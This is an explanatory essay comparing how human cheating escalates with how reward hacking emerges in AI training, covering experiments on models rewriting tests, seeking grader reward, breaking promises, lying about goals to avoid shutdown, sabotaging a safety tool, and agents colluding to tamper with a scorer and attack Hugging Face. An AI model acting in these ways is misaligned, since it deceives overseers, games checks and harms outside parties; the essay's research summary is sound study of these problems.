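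It is also uncertain why dishonesty sometimes grows. *A Spillover Effect of Altruistic Cheating* (2025) found that people who had cheated to benefit others went on to cheat more. The effect disappeared when the researchers later removed the altruistic excuse. This suggests that, at least in that setting, people were relying on a justification and had not simply stopped feeling bad. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* also links escalation to excuses, mainly among people who care less about seeing themselves as moral.

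### Company accounts that began with optimism

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence of sliding comes from accounting. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) studied 49 American companies that the stock-market regulator had accused of misstating their accounts. They classed 13 of these, including Enron and Tyco, as frauds because the regulator said the main motive was personal gain and made executives give up the proceeds.

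In the other 36 companies, the misstatements seem to have begun with a manager's optimistic estimate, or a small overstatement that next year's profits were supposed to cover. When the profits didn't arrive, the manager had to admit the mistake or deliberately misstate more. The median misstatement grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by another 26% in the third, although few cases lasted that long. Underlying profits fell by a median of 38% in the first year, compared with 31% at similar companies that the regulator had not accused, so bad luck alone is not a good explanation for the misstatements.

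A misstatement can grow like this even if the manager becomes no greedier. Suppose a company makes sales of 100 every year but wants to report 110 each year. In the first year, it counts 10 of the second year's sales early. That leaves only 90 to report in the second year, so it must count 20 of the third year's sales early. In the third year, it must count 30 of the fourth year's sales early.

The 13 frauds, by contrast, looked more like jumps than slides. They typically began in a disastrous year, when the median company's underlying income fell by 143%, enough to turn a profit of 100 into a loss of 43. They more often involved invented sales and hidden debts, and the amounts did not rise steadily. The false reporting also continued after performance had stopped getting worse.

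The sample contains only companies that the regulator caught. A growing misstatement is probably easier to notice than a constant one, so sliding may be less common among all misstated accounts than in this sample. The role of optimism is also partly an inference. Schrand and Zechman say they have mixed evidence that the 36 companies had overconfident executives, although two larger samples supported the link between overconfidence and misstatement.

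### Switches in individual records

Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, followed people from one choice to the next. In their pilot experiment, 36 students saw 100 patterns of dots, each for one second, and said whether more dots were on the left or the right. "Left" earned 0.5 cents and "right" earned 5 cents, whether or not the answer was correct. For 52 of the patterns the correct answer was "left", so an honest answer cost the student 4.5 cents each time.

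More than half of the students (52.8%) eventually switched to answering "right" every time, starting anywhere between trial 3 and trial 89. Before switching, they had cheated on about 29% of their opportunities, not much more than the 23% among students who never switched. When the correct answer was "left", their average response time fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds, as if they had stopped looking at the dots, though practice could account for some of the drop.

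Reeck and Ariely counted someone as a switcher if they gave the better-paid answer every time in the last 10% of their opportunities to lie, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. In the pilot this meant only about five lies in a row. Someone who lied at random on 80% of occasions from the start would do that about a third of the time, so the method could mistake them for a switcher. But the pilot's switchers had lied on an average of only 29% of occasions beforehand, so most of them can't have been steady heavy liars. The next experiment provides weaker evidence, because only 19.2% of its 78 participants switched, and they had already been cheating on 47% of occasions, compared with 18% for everyone else.

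Reeck and Ariely also found apparent switches in data from the studies of gradual escalation. When exaggerating helped them and harmed their partner, 52% of the 25 people in the brain scanner ended up exaggerating every time. This rose to 72% when exaggerating helped both, and fell to 8% when it cost them money. The same people took part in all three conditions, so some switched under one payment rule and not under another. Ariely was also an author of the original study, so this is not independent confirmation.

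In one of Welsh's experiments, with 92 people, 26.1% of those whose opportunities to cheat increased gradually became constant cheats, compared with 6.5% of those who were given the opportunities abruptly. If the groups were equal in size, that is 12 people compared with 3. Reeck and Ariely report the same pattern in another of the experiments, with 207 people. They argue that gradual increases lead to more cheating by making people more willing to accept excuses. However, the questions about excuses came after people had switched to constant cheating, so that willingness may have resulted from the cheating.

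### How both can be true

Someone who *slides within a strategy* does more of the same thing, such as exaggerating by 20 pennies and then by 30. Someone who *jumps between strategies* starts doing something else, like the students who stopped judging the dots and just pressed the better-paid key. One person can do both, and small steps may make the later jump possible.

Suppose an employee could gain £500 by claiming expenses for a trip she never took, but the guilt and the risk would feel as bad to her as losing £800. She doesn't make the claim, but she does round up her taxi fares every month. Because nobody objects, the bigger lie comes to feel less bad, by the equivalent of £50 a month. After seven months it feels like losing only £450, so she invents the trip. Her reluctance faded gradually, but her behaviour changed all at once. If the false claim had been worth £1,000, she would have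 made it in the first month, without ever having rounded up a fare.

Small steps can also lead to a jump. A manager who keeps counting next year's sales early will eventually have none left to count, and must then either admit the shortfall or invent sales. This is a plausible route from optimism to outright fraud, but Schrand and Zechman's figures don't show how many companies took it.

### What an overseer would see

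| Pattern | One person's audited records | Average over many people |
|---|---|---|
| Slide within a strategy | Errors that grow from small to large | A gradual rise |
| Jump without a slide | No errors, then a serious one | A gradual rise, if people jump at different times |
| Jump after a slide | Small errors, then a sudden change in their size or kind | A gradual rise, if people jump at different times |

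The averages look much the same in all three cases, as they did for the schools that began cheating in different years. The rising average in the dice experiment therefore doesn't show that individuals slid into cheating.

Individual records are more informative, but only if somebody checks them against the truth. An auditor has several chances to catch a slide while the problem is still small, but can only catch a jump from a clean record afterwards or watch for unusually tempting opportunities. Even a complete record of errors may not show when the strategy changed. In the misstated accounts, an honest mistake one year and a deliberate lie the next could fall on the same smooth curve.

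Feedback may help people notice their own slide. In another of Reeck and Ariely's experiments, with 79 people, 45% of those who saw a running total of their earnings became constant cheats, compared with 10.3% of those who instead saw how often they had answered "left" and "right".

### How far the games reach

Most of these experiments involved students, small sums and a few dozen choices in quick succession, with little or no risk of punishment. *Predictors of Bribe-Taking* points out that the bribes in its game came at random from no particular person, whereas a real official may deal with the same company for years. Neuroscience News claims that cheating in dice games reliably reflects real dishonesty such as fare dodging. If so, the games can help show who is likely to cheat, but they can't show how cheating develops over months or years.

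They also differ from the two-strategy model because lying in the dots game paid ten times as much as honesty from the first trial, so its payoff never had to overtake that of honesty. If people switched partway through, it was probably because their feelings about lying or their level of attention changed. Anyone watching the earnings could also have noticed a switch, since in the 78-person experiment an honest player would have earned $3.20 in a round and a constant cheat $5.

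## Do trained AI systems switch suddenly?

Experiments on AI systems show that reward hacking can take over within a few dozen training steps, although some of the apparent suddenness comes from how researchers measure it. Researchers can record every attempt a system makes. They can also repeat its training with one detail changed to see whether it starts cheating at the same point, which is impossible with a person's life.

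### Thresholds in one study, smooth curves in another

Two older studies gave opposite impressions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a Covid outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies for these settings and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks.

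In one traffic simulation, cars from a slip road have to merge onto a highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The goal is to keep commutes short, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The highway traffic no longer slowed down, and because it greatly outnumbered the cars on the slip road, the average speed rose. But the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck, so the average commute got longer.

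Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the slip road, each with 10 kilometres to go. If the last car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres a second and arrive in about 370 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres a second and arrive in about 333 seconds. The average speed rises to 28.6 metres a second, counting the stopped car as zero. But if that car's journey takes an hour, the average commute also rises, to 489 seconds.

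With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five cases the fall was sudden. One of the four was a Covid simulation whose proxy left out political cost. The larger network there imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. In the fifth case, a diabetes simulation, the fall was gradual. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than it saved. Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were usually still positively correlated when hacking occurred, so a positive correlation did not rule out hacking.

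In the two-strategy model, the proxy score's curve only gets steeper at a switch. In these experiments the score rose rapidly at the threshold, so an overseer would have noticed a change but could easily have mistaken it for an improvement in the agent. Each network was trained separately, so the thresholds show what can happen when a developer replaces a small network with a larger one, but not whether a single network changes abruptly as it trains.

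Pan and colleagues then tested whether software could spot problematic agents without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent and treated large differences as suspicious. A detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Across five tasks, three detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. On the merging task described above, they scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The test sets were small, with 10 to 23 agents per task. More fundamentally, these detectors measure how unusual an agent is, so an agent that had found a better way to merge would look suspicious too.

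In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be pushed to score well on a reward model before its answers get worse, and found smooth curves. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to represent the goal. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, which were the proxies.

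They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R then followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

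Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how fast further optimisation erodes that gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the score is still 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

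*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data.

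Several things could explain why one study found jumps and the other did not. Written answers can change gradually, becoming slightly longer or more flattering, whereas a car either merges or stays put. The gold score is also an average over many prompts, which can hide jumps. Finally, the gold model is the same kind of system as the proxies, so it would have given a high score to an answer that exploited a weakness they all shared.

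The studies also disagree about whether larger, more capable models hack the proxy sooner or to a greater extent. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores hardly changed.

### Hacking that fails, fades and returns

More recent experiments track language models step by step through training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the study of models that could rewrite their own tests, two small models practised medium and hard programming problems for 200 steps. They earned most of their reward for writing programs that passed the tests, and nobody suggested that they rewrite the tests. Training went through three phases.

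| Training steps (approximate) | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Often rewrote the tests, but kept real checks in them | Their programs failed the checks and earned little |
| 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems | They solved few, because the problems were hard |
| From 25 | Rewrote the tests so that they no longer checked anything | They earned high rewards without solving the problems |

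Both models showed this pattern with each of five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run). In the middle phase, hacking declines for about 15 steps and honest attempts replace it, which would mislead an overseer into thinking that training had cured the problem.

The researchers suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they first used easier problems. Phi-4-mini, the better programmer of the two models, kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama 3.2, which solved fewer, still did. They then limited how many correct programs could contribute to each training update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was tighter. The limit weakened the reward for honest solutions without making hacking easier or more rewarding, and in the two-strategy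 model this would also make the lines cross earlier.

Their remedy, *Advantage Modification*, penalises a pattern in the model's internal activity. They first wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that were nearly the same except that one expressed an intention to take an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the differences in the model's activations across 60 pairs to get a direction associated with shortcuts. During training, they measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in this direction on each attempt, and reduced the reward for attempts that scored above the average for the same problem.

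| Training method | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved honestly | Llama 3.2: hacked | Llama 3.2: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from another AI model acting as judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification (better version) | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

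The researchers measured hacking with tests that could be rewritten, and honest solving with locked tests. Advantage Modification restored most of the lost programming ability, but Phi-4-mini still hacked a quarter of the problems. Locking the tests during training worked much better, and the researchers concede that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Advantage Modification is more useful for loopholes that developers can't close, but the researchers didn't test it on any in this experiment.

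### Where the first hacks come from

Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already occurs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traced many hacks to examples that models had imitated before reinforcement learning. In its task, a model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by weakening the test or changing the puzzle. The researchers can always detect these hacks, because it is easy to check the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

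When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these solutions, or fewer than 200, contained a hack because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it got stuck.

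Straight after this stage, the models hardly ever hacked. Once reinforcement learning began, several started hacking within about 100 steps. For two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the rate peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. An audit before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong with either model.

When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the whole process for Qwen2.5-7B with only the honest solutions, hacking stayed near zero and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. This is the best evidence that the hacked examples were responsible. They are not the only cause, since two models had hacked without being given any. They are also not always enough, because Llama 3.1-8B was given them and still hardly ever hacked.

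Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacked examples in a set of 2,000, using 5%, 10% and 20%. In all three models they tried, hacking took longest to rise sharply with the 5% share. In Llama 3.2-3B it eventually reached about 80% with every share, as the amplification arithmetic would predict, because making hacks rarer at the start only delays the point at which they dominate. The simple arithmetic doesn't explain the results in the other two models, where hacking levelled off at 19% and 40% with the 5% share, compared with 45% to 52% with the larger shares.

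The examples also seem to have affected the type of hack. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated them, nearly always tampered with the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle.

Apart from filtering the examples, Khalifa and colleagues tried three remedies during reinforcement learning, all on Qwen2.5-7B:

- A penalty subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model passed by hacking. Honest performance kept improving.
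- Warnings in the prompt stopped hacking faster, but damaged honest performance. With the stricter warning, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.
- *Inoculation prompting* told the model to exploit the loophole during training, then removed this instruction for testing. It nearly eliminated hacking in the tests, but honest performance suffered early on and only partly recovered.

All of these methods brought hacking below 20%. Filtering gave the best honest performance, and it requires someone to check the true answers only once, before training. A penalty requires a reliable way to detect tampering throughout training, which was easy here because every hack changed a file in a way that a simple comparison would reveal.

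### Predicting and delaying the onset

In Deng and colleagues' 325 training runs, the starting rate of hacking did not determine its onset, so they designed their simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset from the whole training recipe. For each programming problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it honestly, hack, or do something else, such as write a program that fails. It doesn't simulate the neural network itself.

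At each simulated step, the program selects the problems that the recipe would use, draws random attempts according to their probabilities, and then adjusts the probabilities for every problem. Attempts that earn more than others on the same problem have a stronger effect. The adjustment uses logarithms. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to "something else". Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

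new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where η is the learning rate. A amplifies or shrinks the change so far, while b adds a change that does not depend on it. Both depend on the latest attempts, including those on other problems. If Δ = 2, ηA = 0.05 and ηb = 0.1, the new value is 2.2, and the ratio of hacks to other outcomes grows by about 22%.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight recipes not used in the fitting. The predicted median onset (the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked) was off by 11.3% on average. The *rank correlation* between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

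For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset in five others. The average error was 23.5% and the rank correlation was 0.67. Since even runs of the same recipe were a poor guide to each other, onset must depend a good deal on chance.

The 11.3% average makes the simulator look slightly better than it is, because it includes one recipe, with a low learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. This probably happened because none of that recipe's runs reached the threshold, in which case the study counts the final step as the onset. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still less than half the 26.9% for the real runs.

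Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a *curriculum*, the order in which the model is given the training problems. They designed several orders, picked four that looked promising in simulation, and tested them in real training. On average, onset came 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders, so training could run for almost twice as long before half the rollouts were hacks. The model also solved slightly more problems without hacking before that point.

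Training on easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with the hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* found that hacking returned sooner when honest reward was scarce, which fits this explanation.

A better curriculum delays hacking but doesn't remove the loophole. The simulator also needs reference runs in which somebody has already labelled the hacks, so it can't predict when a hack that nobody has recognised will begin.

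### Sudden behaviour or sudden measurement?

Even a curve that climbs slowly will cross 50% at some step if it rises far enough, so an onset is not itself evidence of a jump. A better test is how far the onset moves when the threshold changes.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instruction-following and healthcare questions, with a second model as judge. They planted a weakness in the scoring by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because they knew the bonus, they could separate it from the judge's ordinary score. They calculated the onset of reward hacking under 12 pairs of thresholds. Each pair had one threshold for the gap between the two scores and one for how many high-scoring answers had the feature.

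Hacking appeared in six of Wang and colleagues' eight set-ups. In five of the six, the earliest and latest estimates of onset were between 4 and 46 steps apart, in runs where onset came anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the sixth, where the bonus was for a rigid format, they were 142 steps apart. Even when told to use this format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so a hack that takes skill may spread more slowly than one the model can already do. Wang and colleagues call the emergence of hacking "gradual rather than abrupt", but in every case except the rigid format, the planted feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset.

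Even a fast rise in the rate can come from steady learning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If this share is q and its log-odds are z, then

rate of change of q = q(1 − q) × rate of change of z.

When the log-odds rise steadily, the share therefore changes fastest at 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%, as in the earlier example of a rare behaviour taking over.

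However, hacking can accelerate even on the log-odds scale. In the idealised form of training that Moya and colleagues analyse, with a fixed scorer and no random noise, growth in the log-odds has two parts. The first can speed hacking up or slow it down, depending on whether the updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second is never negative and, other things being equal, gets larger as hacks become more common, because hacks then supply more of the reward that drives training.

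The log-odds of hacking during training can therefore help tell the cases apart. If they follow a straight line, ordinary amplification is enough to explain the takeover. If the line bends upwards, something else has changed, such as the model's skill at the hack or its use of the hack on new problems. This check requires a lot of data from the period when hacks are still rare. It is also more useful for forecasting than for judging harm, because users who receive fake solutions 90% of the time are just as badly off if the log-odds rose smoothly.

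There is a similar dispute about "emergent" abilities. Some researchers have reported that certain abilities appear abruptly once language models reach a particular size. Critics reply that all-or-nothing scoring can create such jumps. Suppose a calculation has a ten-digit answer, and successively larger models get each digit right 80%, 95% and 99% of the time. If errors are independent across digits, the models get the whole answer right 11%, 60% and 90% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but marking each digit separately would show steady progress.

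The critics are right that a jump on one measure does not establish a jump in what the model has learned. But the all-or-nothing measure is sometimes the one that matters, for instance to someone who needs the correct total. A hack can also be all-or-nothing, because a half-finished one usually earns no reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a count of successful hacks would show a sudden change at around step 25, while a count of attempts would show hacking from the first step. Both measures are valid, but long before the models were good at hacking, the attempts would have warned an overseer that they were inclined to do it.

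It can be hard to tell what has changed even when the fall in performance is large. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. They had told the model to end each response with a clear answer. After training, the share of responses that did so had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy, which counted missing answers as wrong, had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model seemed to have learned to sound like a lawyer without giving a clear answer.

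However, the experiment cut off every response after 256 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. If a response gives its answer last, running even slightly over the limit removes the whole answer. A gradual increase in length could therefore have removed most of the answers, even if the model never learned to avoid committing itself. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without repeating the test with a higher limit. They also trained only one model, once. Only about 35 of the 320 final responses contained an answer, which is too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

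The early results look more like a gradual change than a sudden one. On a set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a warning score that measured how lawyerly a response looked. It depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy was rewarding, so by the end nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. They suggest asking for the answer first, rewarding length only up to what fits within the limit, and penalising responses without an answer.

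The traffic experiment is harder to explain as an effect of measurement. Commute time is continuous, and waiting on the slip road is a different behaviour from merging. But Pan and colleagues compared separately trained networks of a limited number of sizes. A network between two of those sizes might have merged half the time, and two networks of neighbouring sizes could differ partly by chance.

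## What do models do once they aim at the scorer?

A model that cheats on a test may have learned only a habit. Suppose training has rewarded a model for inserting a command that skips difficult software tests, and it now inserts the command whenever a test looks hard. Another model may insert the same command because it has worked out that the scorer counts a skipped test as a pass. The two models have identical records until the developers block the command. The first model then stops cheating, while the second looks for something else that the scorer counts as a pass.

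The second model is *reward-seeking*, meaning it acts on a belief about what the scorer rewards. It doesn't need a loophole, and it will work honestly if it believes that the scorer rewards honest work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late *checkpoint* (a copy saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for an odd number, but some data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, the model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

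Reward-seeking also makes faster switches possible. In the training experiments described so far, hacking became dominant only after dozens of steps, because training had to amplify it. A reward-seeking model can change its strategy from one task to the next, without further training, if its beliefs about the scorer change.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on what else a model learns when it learns to hack its rewards. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined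 wrongdoers and fake compliance with safety rules, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

In one case, when somebody asked the model about its goals, it reasoned that admitting its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers would get it shut down, so it lied and said it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, so an overseer who tested it only by chatting would have seen nothing wrong.

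The experiment is evidence about what can happen once a model has found such hacks, but it doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided, because the researchers supplied hints.

The researchers then varied the prompt that the model saw during training. When the prompt strictly warned against reward hacking, the other misconduct became much more common. When the prompt presented reward hacking as allowed, the other misconduct became much less common. Khalifa and colleagues also tried this second approach, called inoculation prompting, on their number puzzles. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't connect hacking with deception and sabotage. A model that hacks despite a prohibition earns its reward by disobeying, and may learn to disobey in other ways too.

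In the number puzzles, by contrast, warnings reduced hacking. The two results are compatible if a warning helps when the model obeys it and does harm when the model hacks anyway. Højmark and colleagues describe permission to hack as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which training with it still had unwanted effects on behaviour elsewhere.

There is separate evidence that small hacks can lead to bigger ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless examples of reward hacking went on to hack in tests where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. It adds that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the result.

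### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the scorer rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a comprehension, which is a compact expression, or with a longer loop. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used comprehensions 80%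 of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that put users first would show a negative gap.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The opposing preference is also necessary, because without it a model might use comprehensions on the assumption that users liked whatever the grader rewarded. In an early version with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and started using them.

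To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right target, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training. This is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

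They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later checkpoints hadn't just become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

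All four checkpoints came from one training run, and averages over 14 sets of tasks can't show whether the change was sudden on any one set. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat the measurement during training and treat a sudden rise as a possible sign that the grader is rewarding something unintended, though nobody has yet validated this use.

They also tested whether learning specific hacks makes a model more reward-seeking in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing them wouldn't explain the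 change. The difference between the two models suggests that the same kind of training can leave one model mostly with a habit of editing tests and another with a broader tendency to seek reward.

### When honesty and reward conflict

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test models on a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

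| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before training on any documents, so the documents didn't have to teach it to be dishonest. The belief that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour. In one attempt, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user.

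When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one was dishonest 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier one. An overseer whose test led the model to believe this would conclude that training had improved it. The late checkpoint also showed the larger gap in a second test, which pressured it to falsify reports to a regulator.

Training on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret. The difference between the 16-point and 78-point gaps is better evidence, because both checkpoints were trained on the same documents.

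### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

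The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks, because the test's developers had included software that can't be broken into in the specified way. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

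Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they started several large projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about other runs of the test that would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer seemed a stronger motive than stealing answers.

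The belief was false. OpenAI had never implemented the second check, so submitting the flags would have worked. The agents had ended up with a strategy far from the task, though each step made sense given the previous one. They first looked for a cheat, then studied the scorer, and then attacked an unrelated company for clues about the scorer.

The attack earned the agents no points, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. An overseer who watched only the scores would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The attack also fits the earlier account of planners, which can pursue a distant strategy before it has ever paid off. But the investigation didn't cover how training produced this behaviour, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

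Reward-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board both before and during the attack quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, and the impossible tasks may have had this effect here.

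The evidence about motives comes mainly from the agents' messages and written reasoning. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though all the examples they found were small.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's investigation found that reward gaming contributed to the incident, and that the agents had been running with reduced safeguards. The incident therefore shows that such agents can behave this way, but it can't be used to estimate how often the publicly released versions would.

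### Why published cheating rates disagree

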